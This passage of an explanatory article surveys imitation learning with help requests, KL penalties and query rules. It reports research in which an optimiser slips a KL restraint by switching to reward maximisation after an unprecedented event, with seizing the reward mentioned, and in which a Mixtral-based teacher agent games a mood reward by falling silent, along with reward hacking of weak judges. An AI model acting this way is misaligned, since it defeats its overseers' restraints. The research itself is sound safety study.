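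It also queries at random with a small probability, so that the standard learner keeps improving. After each random query, every policy that predicted the wrong answer loses about 63% of its weight relative to the others.

Suppose the file contains an approved request for £600 and a refused one for £1,500, and the threshold is £200:

| New request | Proposed answer | Nearest request with that answer | Assistant |
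|---|---|---|---|
| £700 | approve | £100 away | approves |
| £700 | refuse | £800 away | asks |
| £1,400 | refuse | £100 away | refuses |
| £5,000 | refuse | £3,500 away | asks |

The second row shows why the comparison uses only requests with the same answer. The £700 request is close to a familiar one, but the proposal to refuse it has no nearby precedent.

The algorithm requires a mentor who always chooses the same action in the same context. It therefore does not cover a manager who approves half of all early-Friday requests at random, but the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues does.

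### From few mistakes to high reward

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first adapts a learner that receives the right answer after every step so that it works with only occasional answers. If the learner receives a random one in 20 of the answers, its expected number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most about 20. A learner that would make at most 10 mistakes with full feedback would then make at most about 200 on average.

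The second adds the distance test. The standard learner limits the number of mistakes, and the test limits the harm from each mistake to L × ε, because the mentor chose the same action in a context at most ε away. With 200 mistakes, L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the total added risk of disaster is at most 0.02.

The third concerns ordinary reward, such as the value of the work that the assistant gets done. Avoiding disaster does not usually guarantee high reward, since an assistant that does nothing may be perfectly safe. But the bound from the second reduction holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof chooses payoffs that represent the chance of moving on to the states that the mentor would have reached. If the learner's total shortfall on all such payoffs is at most δ, its states stay close to the mentor's, and

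regret ≤ (T + 1) × δ

over T steps, when each step pays between 0 and 1. This version also assumes that a borrowed answer earns nearly the same reward. With δ = 0.02, the learner loses at most about 2% of the maximum reward.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even without resets and with infinitely many possible contexts. They describe this as the first such guarantee. The guarantee also requires that contexts not concentrate too heavily in any small region, unless the class of policies meets a stricter limit on complexity.

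### The price of many dimensions

Regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions in the encoding. Since the exponent is below 1, their averages per step shrink as T grows, but very slowly when n is large. The table's first three columns are for a million steps.

| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Average regret per step | Steps needed for an average of 0.1 |
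|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 10²² |

The average number of queries per step follows the same formula as the average regret, so with ten dimensions the learner may query on about half of all steps.

This happens because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space. If each side of the space is one unit long, a grid with cells 0.1 units wide has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. The algorithm compensates by loosening its threshold, so in ten dimensions it accepts precedents more than a quarter of a unit away.

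The learner's total added risk of disaster over a run also follows the formula, so it is about 0.1 for a million steps in two dimensions. This total cannot fall during a run, but it is lower when the planned run is longer because the designer sets a stricter threshold from the start.

Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for learners that can recover from every error. The exponent therefore seems to come from learning by distance rather than from the danger of permanent mistakes. An imitator with existing records might do better than the figures in the table, because the proof assumes it starts with none. The office assistant would have many domestic precedents from three years of replies, but it would still need new ones for the foreign office.

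### Earlier guarantees for a finite number of states

Earlier work on permanent mistakes did not need a measure of distance, because it assumed a finite number of states. Kosoy also assumes a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The learner repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan under it for a while. It takes an action only if the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

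The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability p. An advisor who makes the best choice only 10% of the time, and a safe but inferior one otherwise, is good enough. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the learner can outperform the advisor. The learner of Plaut and colleagues also accepts a mentor who makes poor choices, but it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor.

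The number of delegations is limited because each one gives the learner evidence about which hypothesis is true. When the learner delegates an action that its current hypothesis recommends, the advisor takes that action with probability at least p under that hypothesis, but with probability zero under another remaining hypothesis. The learner discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a cut-off η, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηp) for N hypotheses. With N = 100, η = 0.001 and p = 0.1, this bound is about 46,000, ignoring constants. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about ηN, or 10%.

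In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) study a learner that gets a different kind of help. It specifies a policy and requests a sample run of it, which a simulator could supply. In a large class of environments with traps, their measure of regret over T steps grows with √T and the number of requested steps with log T. For a million steps, these are about 1,000 and 14, ignoring constants. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that both bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case they grow in proportion to T.

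### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow to respond. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that already has a policy for its task and must choose at each step whether to commit to it or abstain. If the learner abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and doesn't find out what reward it would have received by committing. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

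The learner knows one fully familiar point, where committing has a positive reward, and can measure each context's distance from it. The reward for committing is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each context is an independent draw from the same distribution.

Careless exploration can lead to infinite expected regret. This happens, for example, if a learner always commits on its first step, the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance from the familiar point, and distances vary so widely that their average is infinite. Many standard algorithms carry this risk because they begin by trying every action once.

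Caution cannot solve every case either. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and every context lies 1,000 units away. With L = 1, committing might yield a reward of 1 every time or −999 every time. Trying once loses 999 in the bad case and never trying forgoes 1,000 in the good case, so no learner can guarantee low regret in both.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a distance of ln T from the familiar point:

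1. Divide this zone into small cells.
2. Outside the zone, always abstain.
3. Inside it, commit unless the results in the present cell show, with a margin for error, that committing there has a negative reward.

The zone does not expand during a run. A longer planned run has a wider zone because it leaves more time to make up for a loss. The radius is about 7 for 1,000 steps and about 14 for a million, so with L = 1, the expected loss from one attempt in a million-step run is at most about 14.

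The regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × share of contexts outside the zone.

For any fixed distribution, average regret per step eventually approaches zero, but this can be extremely slow. With two dimensions and a million steps, the bound's first term is about 83 per step, ignoring constants. A learner that always abstains loses at most 1 per step, so the bound is not useful until about 10²⁰ steps. The second term can also shrink slowly. If the share of contexts beyond distance r is 1/r, the learner must abstain on about 7% of steps in a million-step run and 5% in a billion-step run.

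The assumption that data are drawn independently from one distribution would fail for the office assistant when the foreign office opens. The assistant would also need to see how well its replies worked. A lack of complaints might show that a reply was acceptable, but not that the manager would have sent it.

### Who decides what counts as similar?

All the distance-based guarantees assume that the learner measures similarity correctly. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' work needs only the distance to the nearest relevant precedent, not L or the full encoding. They acknowledge that knowing this distance is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

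This assumption includes much of what it means to generalise. Suppose an encoding describes each travel request only by its price and length. A foreign request can then be identical to a domestic one, so the assistant answers it. If the encoding also includes the country of the office that sent the request, the same request is far from every precedent, so the assistant asks. Domestic records fit both encodings equally well, so they cannot show which is right, just as they could not distinguish the generous manager from the strict one.

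Adding every feature that might matter would be safer, but it would raise the average in the table. If the encoding also included the sender's rank, the season, the urgency and five other details, it would grow from two dimensions to ten, and the average at a million steps would rise from 0.10 to 0.53, even if none of the eight extra features affected the manager's decisions.

Two situations can be close by a mathematically valid distance and still call for different actions. For the coffee robot, a picture with a small vase may differ from a familiar picture in only a few pixels. Plaut adds that smoothness assumptions have trouble with close calls, such as a car that passes within inches of another. The near miss and the crash are almost the same situation, but only the crash is irreparable. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 over 10 centimetres, L must be at least 10 per metre, and the regret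 bound, which is proportional to L, is at least ten times as high as with L = 1 per metre.

Plaut leaves open whether standard novelty detectors measure distance in a suitable space. These detectors can miss changes that matter, as several did in the video game CoinRun when researchers moved a coin. The guarantees are most credible where a few measured quantities determine the risk and specialists can check that small differences in them are harmless. The size and density of a spot on an X-ray might be such quantities. Nobody has a comparable list for written requests, and an assistant would have to learn its measure of similarity from the same records that fail to settle what to do in unfamiliar cases.

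## When another system optimises against the imitator

Developers of language models also use imitators to restrain a different system, one trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as possible. Suppose the company trains a new office assistant to maximise the ratings that staff give its replies. Approving every request would earn high ratings, so the company penalises the new assistant for departing from the old one, which imitates the manager. The old assistant never abstains in this role. It assigns a probability to every possible reply, even in contexts that the manager's records do not cover.

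### A penalty for departing from the imitator

The imitator's policy serves as the base policy, and KL divergence measures how far the new assistant's policy π departs from it. For a single decision,

KL(π ‖ base) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / base(a)),

where the sum is over all actions and the result is in nats. If the base policy sends a certain reply once in 1,000 times and the new assistant always sends it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Over a whole conversation, the expected costs of the individual decisions add up. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, any policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite divergence, so the penalty amounts to a ban.

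KL regularisation means training the system to maximise its expected reward minus λ times this divergence, where the developers choose λ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an honest reply has a reward of 0.5 and a base probability of 0.999, while a flattering one has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 0.001:

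| Penalty weight λ | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

Korbak and colleagues point out that a system without a penalty would send only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The penalty therefore also preserves variety.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the base policy is often a model that has already been trained further on example replies, not the raw text predictor. Both are imitators. The base policy rarely rules out an output entirely, because language models give almost every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

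### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (October 2024) that this penalty can fail when the base policy only approximates the person the developers trust. Their first example has two outcomes. Suppose the manager never sends one employee's salary file to another, but the imitator gives this a 1% chance and the new assistant also does it 1% of the time.

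| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| Of the manager from the imitator | 0.01 |
| Of the new assistant from the imitator | 0 |
| Of the new assistant from the manager | infinite |

The first two figures can be arbitrarily small while the third stays infinite. Imitation training reduces only the first, and the penalty controls only the second. If leaking files earned a reward, the new assistant could raise its leak rate from 1% to 3% with a penalty of 0.013 nats, or leak a file every time with a penalty of 4.6 nats.

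### Why a new situation weakens the restraint

In the earlier proofs, the imitator could stop or ask when it could not tell what the demonstrator would do. An imitator that must always answer has to spread its probability over every action it has not ruled out, including some the demonstrator would never take. An optimiser can then pick whichever of these actions earns the most reward.

A careful imitator that follows Occam's razor gives more weight to behaviour with a short description, so simple acts are the hardest for it to exclude. "Get as much reward as possible" is a short description, even if carrying it out is complicated. The argument also depends on near-maximal reward being a bad outcome. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell have in mind an agent that could keep its reward near the maximum only by seizing control of whatever sets the reward. If the reward measured exactly what people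 wanted, the imitator's weakness would matter much less.

Their Theorem 1 concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program able to predict actions and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. Let E be an event that has never happened before and now occurs. Pick any target v below the highest value that the idealised predictor expects any policy to achieve. Then there is a policy with an expected value above v whose divergence from the imitator over the whole rest of the run, in bits, is less than

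Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the function being maximised, and h is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through policies. The proof goes like this:

1. Take any program that predicts the manager's actions.
2. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then maximises reward. This takes at most Δ extra bits.
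3. The variant's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Before E the two make identical predictions, so no record can change that ratio.
4. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight is on such variants. An optimiser that does what they predict therefore pays at most Δ bits.

If Δ = 20, the variants hold about a millionth of the weight, and the optimiser incurs a penalty of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. A real search program would be longer, but 20 keeps the arithmetic easy. The penalty applies only once, so over the next 1,000 replies it averages at most 0.014 nats per reply. The new assistant could copy the imitator without penalty until the foreign office opens, and then switch.

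The formula includes neither how safely the manager behaves nor the number of records. More records help only by using up the simple events, so that the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. After 7,294,316 requests, "request number ten million" is still a new event with a short description. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

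The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists that needs only a small budget, but it doesn't show that training will find it. A budget well below Δ could still rule that policy out, but a tight limit also blocks useful improvement. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a worst-case example in which a system can get within ε of the best possible reward only if the penalty weight shrinks in proportion to ε.

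Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence, which at least rules out any action that the base policy would never take. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let the new assistant leak salary files 1% of the time even if the base policy copied the manager perfectly. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely.

### The teacher who fell silent

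*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also reports an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate program scored the reply's mood from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received that score as a reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

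Mixtral was also the base policy. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a workable setting. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped it from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

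The agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish mutual silence, which then took almost none of the budget to continue. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget trying to make the student reply with silence, but had only moderate success.

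GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less optimisation, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat agent | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| Base model over 20-nat agent | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

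A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always follow a pattern that the base model produces about once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them, as in the salary example. Nobody counted such conversations, so this conclusion rests on judgement.

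The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the total budget. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, but the teacher did not become more like the base model. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

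The theory's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple *because* they maximise reward remains untested, since silence is simple anyway and happened to suit this reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian reasoner, and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an optimiser can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people seldom show. Part of the effect may arise because text predictors tend to continue any pattern already on the page, which would make the penalty for staying silent especially low.

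### Later tests of the penalty

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) supports the concern with a more typical set-up. Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge based on a 14-billion-parameter model, then had a stronger model grade the results. They tried no penalty and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every version learned similar ways to get high scores from the weaker judge but not from the stronger one. The researchers note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty in 2023.

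In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary learned reward performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. The researchers then retrained the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it would not overrate poor answers. With the pessimistic model, removing the penalty raised the policy's win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%, although its divergence from the base policy rose from 11.6 to 114.0. A large departure from the imitator can thus be harmless if the reward is hard to exploit. This approach makes the reward cautious without changing the imitator, so it depends on the reward model giving bad behaviour low scores in new situations.

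*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that resembles the one-off switch to silence. The argument concerns models that are rewarded when their final answer matches the majority of their own attempts. Changing a long chain of reasoning incurs a penalty at every step, but the reward depends only on the last few tokens. A model therefore gets the reward with the smallest penalty by leaving its reasoning unchanged and ending every attempt with the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

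### Regularising to a pessimistic imitator

The repair that Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell propose is to use the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. While the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, that imitator's probabilities (each the minimum across the set) never exceed the demonstrator's own, so for any policy π

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator).

A policy that stays within a budget of 10 nats from the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the manager. In the earlier case of moderate disagreement, the manager approves with probability 0.7 and the pessimistic imitator with probability 0.5. A new assistant that always approved would be 0.36 nats from the manager, but the penalty would use its distance from the pessimistic imitator, which is 0.69 nats.

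This blocks the strategy behind Theorem 1. Programs that switch to maximising reward may still be among the candidates, but they cannot raise the minimum. If the manager never sends out salary files and her true policy is in the top set, the minimum for that action is zero, so no finite budget allows it. The researchers describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

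The probabilities a pessimistic imitator assigns can add up to much less than 1, and then every policy that always acts has a large KL divergence from the imitator. For the overseas course they add up to 0.1, so the divergence is at least ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, whatever the assistant does. For the first request from the foreign office they add up to zero, and the divergence is infinite. The optimiser must therefore be free to decline, ideally by asking the manager to choose. If an unfinished run scores zero, the optimiser still has a reason to act whenever the limit on divergence allows. The researchers are encouraged by the proof that the pessimistic imitator asks for help less often over time. However, that proof covers an imitator acting for itself, and an optimiser that seeks out unusual situations might need help more often.

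The paper acknowledges that its repair is untested, because the pessimistic imitator has no practical version yet, and that the system sometimes has to ask for help. Staying near human behaviour also limits how far a system can surpass people, and the paper predicts performance that is "decently-superhuman" at best. A manager might gladly accept a cheaper travel plan that she would never have thought of, but the restraint would penalise the steps towards it. The negative result concerns an idealised imitator that cannot exist in practice, but the paper argues that a failure under such careful reasoning should still worry anyone building more careful imitators.

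Methods that combine several models come closest to the proposal so far. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate portions of a dataset of human preferences, then combines them with a worst-case rule that favours actions on which they agree. Agreement gives little protection against behaviour that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their consensus sampling could stop a backdoor planted in one model but not a prompt that makes most models misbehave. Silence might also pass if every language model in the group assigned it about the same probability as Mixtral did.

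### What developers do now

In 2024, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell wrote that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation to a predictive base policy, but this is no longer true. Lambert traces the change in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models. The first project to train language models on human feedback set a target KL divergence and adjusted the penalty by up to 2% at each update to stay near that target. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed penalty, and many recipes for reasoning models and agents now have none.

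*GLM-5* (2026), for instance, removed the penalty from its reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no penalty and no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that Lambert helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version left it out.

Part of the reason is that many of these systems learn from rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert considers such rewards much harder to exploit than learned ones. The office assistant would not benefit, because no program can check whether the manager would have sent a particular reply.

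Developers still limit how fast a model changes, but they now tend to measure the change from the version that generated the latest training samples. GLM-5's reasoning training ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the generating version and the version being trained. This keeps training stable but does not tie the model to any record of human behaviour.

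Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. This may preserve much of what the model learned by imitation. But this tendency, like the penalty, favours closeness to the imitator, and the salary example shows that such closeness can guarantee little about what the person would decide.

Other developers keep a KL penalty but update the reference policy during training. Huang and colleagues proved that, with a fixed reference, a basic training method can make the best answer exponentially unlikely even while the average reward rises. In their example, the base model gives that answer at least one time in six, and the penalty becomes strong only after most of the damage has occurred. They recommend resetting the reference to the latest policy at intervals, as some existing recipes do, so that each stage can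 have a strong penalty without blocking long-term progress.

If a restraint is based on a person's behaviour, resetting its reference at each stage of training removes the link to that behaviour. Suppose the original imitator leaks a salary file once in 100,000 times, and each stage makes a leak ten times as likely. After five stages, the assistant leaks the file every time. It has then diverged from the original imitator by 11.5 nats, but no stage has diverged from its own reference by more than 2.3 nats.

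## Experiments in games, simulators and robots

### SeqRejectron in five simulated environments

Goel and colleagues tested SeqRejectron in five simulated environments. SeqRejectron is their rule that stops an imitator when other policies that fit the demonstrator's records disagree with it. In each environment, the demonstrator was a program trained by reinforcement learning, and the imitator learned from 30 of its episodes. The researchers then made the environment harder. Whenever the imitator stopped, the demonstrator took over for the rest of the episode.

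The main measure is how much of the gap between the imitator's score and the demonstrator's these handovers close in the harder environment. If the imitator alone scores 40 and the demonstrator scores 100, closing half the gap gives a joint score of 70. The researchers set the stopping threshold using only the original environment, where they aimed for handovers in at most 5% of episodes.

| Environment | What changed | Share of the gap recovered | Original episodes with a handover |
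|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari) | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (Atari) | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of their torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Each figure is an average over eight runs of 100 episodes per environment. An imitator that handed over at random in 5% of episodes would recover about 5% of the gap, so SeqRejectron reacts to the change.

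However, the measure does not count handovers in the harder environment, so an imitator that always handed over at the first step there would recover the whole gap. In Pendulum, a single well-chosen validator (a policy whose disagreement can stop the imitator) disagreed with the imitator in 96% of the harder episodes, so the demonstrator probably controlled the pendulum much of the time. The 99.8% shows that the imitator stopped in time, but it does not show that the imitator could handle the heavier pendulum.

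### Which validators worked

The researchers approximated the version space because nobody can list every neural network that fits a set of records. In Pendulum, they trained 100 networks on the demonstrations and kept those that matched every recorded action, which left between 8 and 80 per run. SeqRejectron then chose its validators from this pool in committees of three.

SeqRejectron's careful choice of validators helped in Pendulum. With handovers in 5% of original episodes, SeqRejectron left 0.2% of the gap, while validators picked at random from the same pool left 27%. In the other four environments, randomly picked validators did as well as SeqRejectron, within the noise, as did a simple ensemble rule that stops the imitator when the pool's total disagreement with it passes a threshold.

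The contents of the pool mattered more. In BipedalWalker, the researchers first used clones of the imitator as validators, trained on resampled versions of the same demonstrations, and the imitator recovered only 16% of the gap. It recovered 51% when they instead trained the validators to disagree with the imitator on recordings of the demonstrator in the harder environment. In an easier setting of Freeway, the demonstrator took the same action in every training context, so the clones all learned to take that action and never stopped the imitator.

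How disagreement was measured mattered too when the demonstrator varied its choices. In Space Invaders, adding up small differences in probability recovered 68% of the gap, with handovers in 5% of original episodes. Counting only the steps where the validators' most likely action differed from the imitator's recovered 4%. These validators also only loosely approximated the theory. In six of the eight runs, none of the 25 candidates fitted the records closely enough for the theorem to apply.

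Some changes defeated the method:

- In BipedalWalker, it recovered only 11–14% of the gap when the motors kept 60% of their torque or when the walker faced wind.
- After a single shove at the start of an episode, it recovered nothing, because the later contexts looked like those in training.
- In a version of Space Invaders where the demonstrator always took its most likely action, the handover came so late that the joint score was worse than the imitator's alone.

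The pattern was similar in Freeway, where the method recovered between 68% and 94% of the gap across seven game modes. It did worst in the mode whose traffic speed was closest to the original, so a change can be small enough to go undetected and still lower the imitator's score.

### A coin in an unfamiliar place

CoinRun is a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the program jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall.

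This program learned by trial and error from rewards, not by imitation. But recordings of a skilled player on the same training levels wouldn't show which goal the player had either, because getting the coin and going to the right-hand wall would take the same moves. More varied training can distinguish the two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

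Trinh and colleagues let their program ask for help at any step. A second program, trained on levels with moved coins, then chose one action and handed back control. The researchers compared several rules on 1,000 levels:

- Five rules asked when the program seemed unsure which action to take, for example when its top probability was low. All five did better than no help, and they did about equally well.
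- Two rules used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a compact region containing the familiar inputs and flags anything outside it. One examined the screen and the other examined the program's internal features. Both did better than the five uncertainty rules.
- A baseline asked at random with a fixed probability at each step. It clearly beat the uncertainty rules and roughly matched the novelty detectors.

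With the uncertainty rules, the program asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the test levels themselves, which would be impossible in normal use, to see how much better a rule could be. Both did far better than the other rules and outperformed the helper playing alone. The rule that used the screen image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the program's internal features requested help less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers conclude that the program's features probably do not represent the coin at all, so no rule based on them can detect that it has moved.

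### Handing over for the rest of the level

Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the helper, once given control, kept it until the end of the level. The baseline decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. Only two simple rules clearly beat this baseline. Under one, the program asked for help when it gave no action a high probability, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and the Deep SVDD detectors did no better than the baseline.

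Asking at random on every step works because the longer a level takes, the more likely the program is to ask. If the probability is 1% per step, a program that finds the coin in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking before then. One that is still wandering after 500 steps has a 99% chance of having asked. Plaut points out that this rule succeeds only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall killed the player, most of these requests would come too late.

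Random requests at each step did well in both studies, but the top-probability rule went from worse than random to one of the best. Different baselines explain part of the change. Permanent handover probably also made late requests more useful, because a helper who takes over at the wall can walk back to the coin. If the helper chooses only one action, control returns to a program that still heads for the wall.

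### Why the two sets of results differ

SeqRejectron recovered most of the gap in several environments, while the CoinRun rules had modest success at best. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The CoinRun studies counted requests in the changed levels, so a rule that always asked there would do no better than the baseline. Goel and colleagues counted handovers only in the original environment, so an imitator that always handed over after the change would get a perfect score as long as it rarely did so before.

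SeqRejectron also had more information than most of the rules that Trinh and colleagues compared. Its designers had recordings of the demonstrator in the harder environment, and in the two hardest cases they used these to train validators that would disagree. Trinh and colleagues' rules used nothing from the levels with moved coins, except for two rules that the researchers trained on those levels to see what was possible.

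The changes were also different. A weak motor or a heavy pendulum soon puts an imitator in positions that weren't in its training data, where models trained on the same data tend to make different predictions. Moving the coin changes a few pixels and leaves the route to the wall as familiar as before, so if every member of an ensemble has learned to run right, their predictions will match all the way there.

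Learning from rewards may explain less of the difference than it first seems to. Trinh and colleagues say the program's training led it to ignore anything that did not affect its reward. Imitation training gives a program just as little incentive to represent a coin that never changes the demonstrator's next move, and the clones in Freeway, which were imitators, failed in a similar way.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert. The 19 test environments included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. At each step the learner could act or let the expert act, and each expert step reduced the score. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence scores did significantly better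 than Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, in ten environments.

The learners could not practise with the expert beforehand, so the researchers simulated its help to set the thresholds. They used the fully trained learner as the expert and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, as the learner. Setting the thresholds under the true test conditions made little difference in most environments, but rules trained directly on the test environments did much better in ten of the 19. Badly set thresholds were therefore not the main problem. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a cut-off on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

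### Query rules for robots

In the CoinRun tests, the learner did not learn from the help it received. Robotics researchers have also long used queries to collect new training data. DAgger queries the expert in every context the imitator reaches, and later rules are meant to limit queries to contexts where an answer is likely to help. The table draws on the history in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*.

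| Rule | When it asks | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | In every context the imitator reaches | Must label everything, but can do so after the episode |
| Confidence threshold | When the imitator's top probability is low | Skips the cases where the imitator is confident, including those where it is wrong |
| SafeDAgger | When a separate classifier predicts that the imitator is unsafe | Labels fewer contexts, but must take over immediately and may have to do so often |
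| EnsembleDAgger | When several policies disagree by more than a fixed amount | Labels only disputed contexts, with no need to take over during the episode |
| LazyDAgger | When a second network estimates that the imitator's action is uncertain | Stays in control for longer stretches, so switches less often |
| ThriftyDAgger | When policies disagree unusually strongly or a learned estimate of safety is low | Can set a target for the share of steps that need help |

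Querying the demonstrator whenever policies disagree can waste queries when several actions are acceptable. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the demonstrator sometimes chose left and sometimes right. Policies trained on these records may pick different sides even though the situation is familiar, as in the early-Friday problem.

### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

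Most of these rules need a threshold tuned for each task. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out data for a chosen error rate.

Suppose the office assistant gives a probability to each of three replies: approve, refuse, or forward to finance. The company sets aside 19 past requests that the assistant did not train on. For each request, the score is 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the manager's actual reply, so a high score means the assistant rated her reply as unlikely.

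The company wants sets of replies that include the manager's own reply at least 90% of the time:

1. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and take the 18th score. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For each new request, keep every reply whose score would be at most 0.75, which means every reply with a probability of at least 0.25.
4. If only one reply remains, send it. Otherwise, ask the manager.

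| New request | Approve | Refuse | Forward | Replies kept | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train ticket | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | approve | approves |
| New laptop | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | approve, refuse | asks |
| Early Friday | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | approve, refuse | asks |

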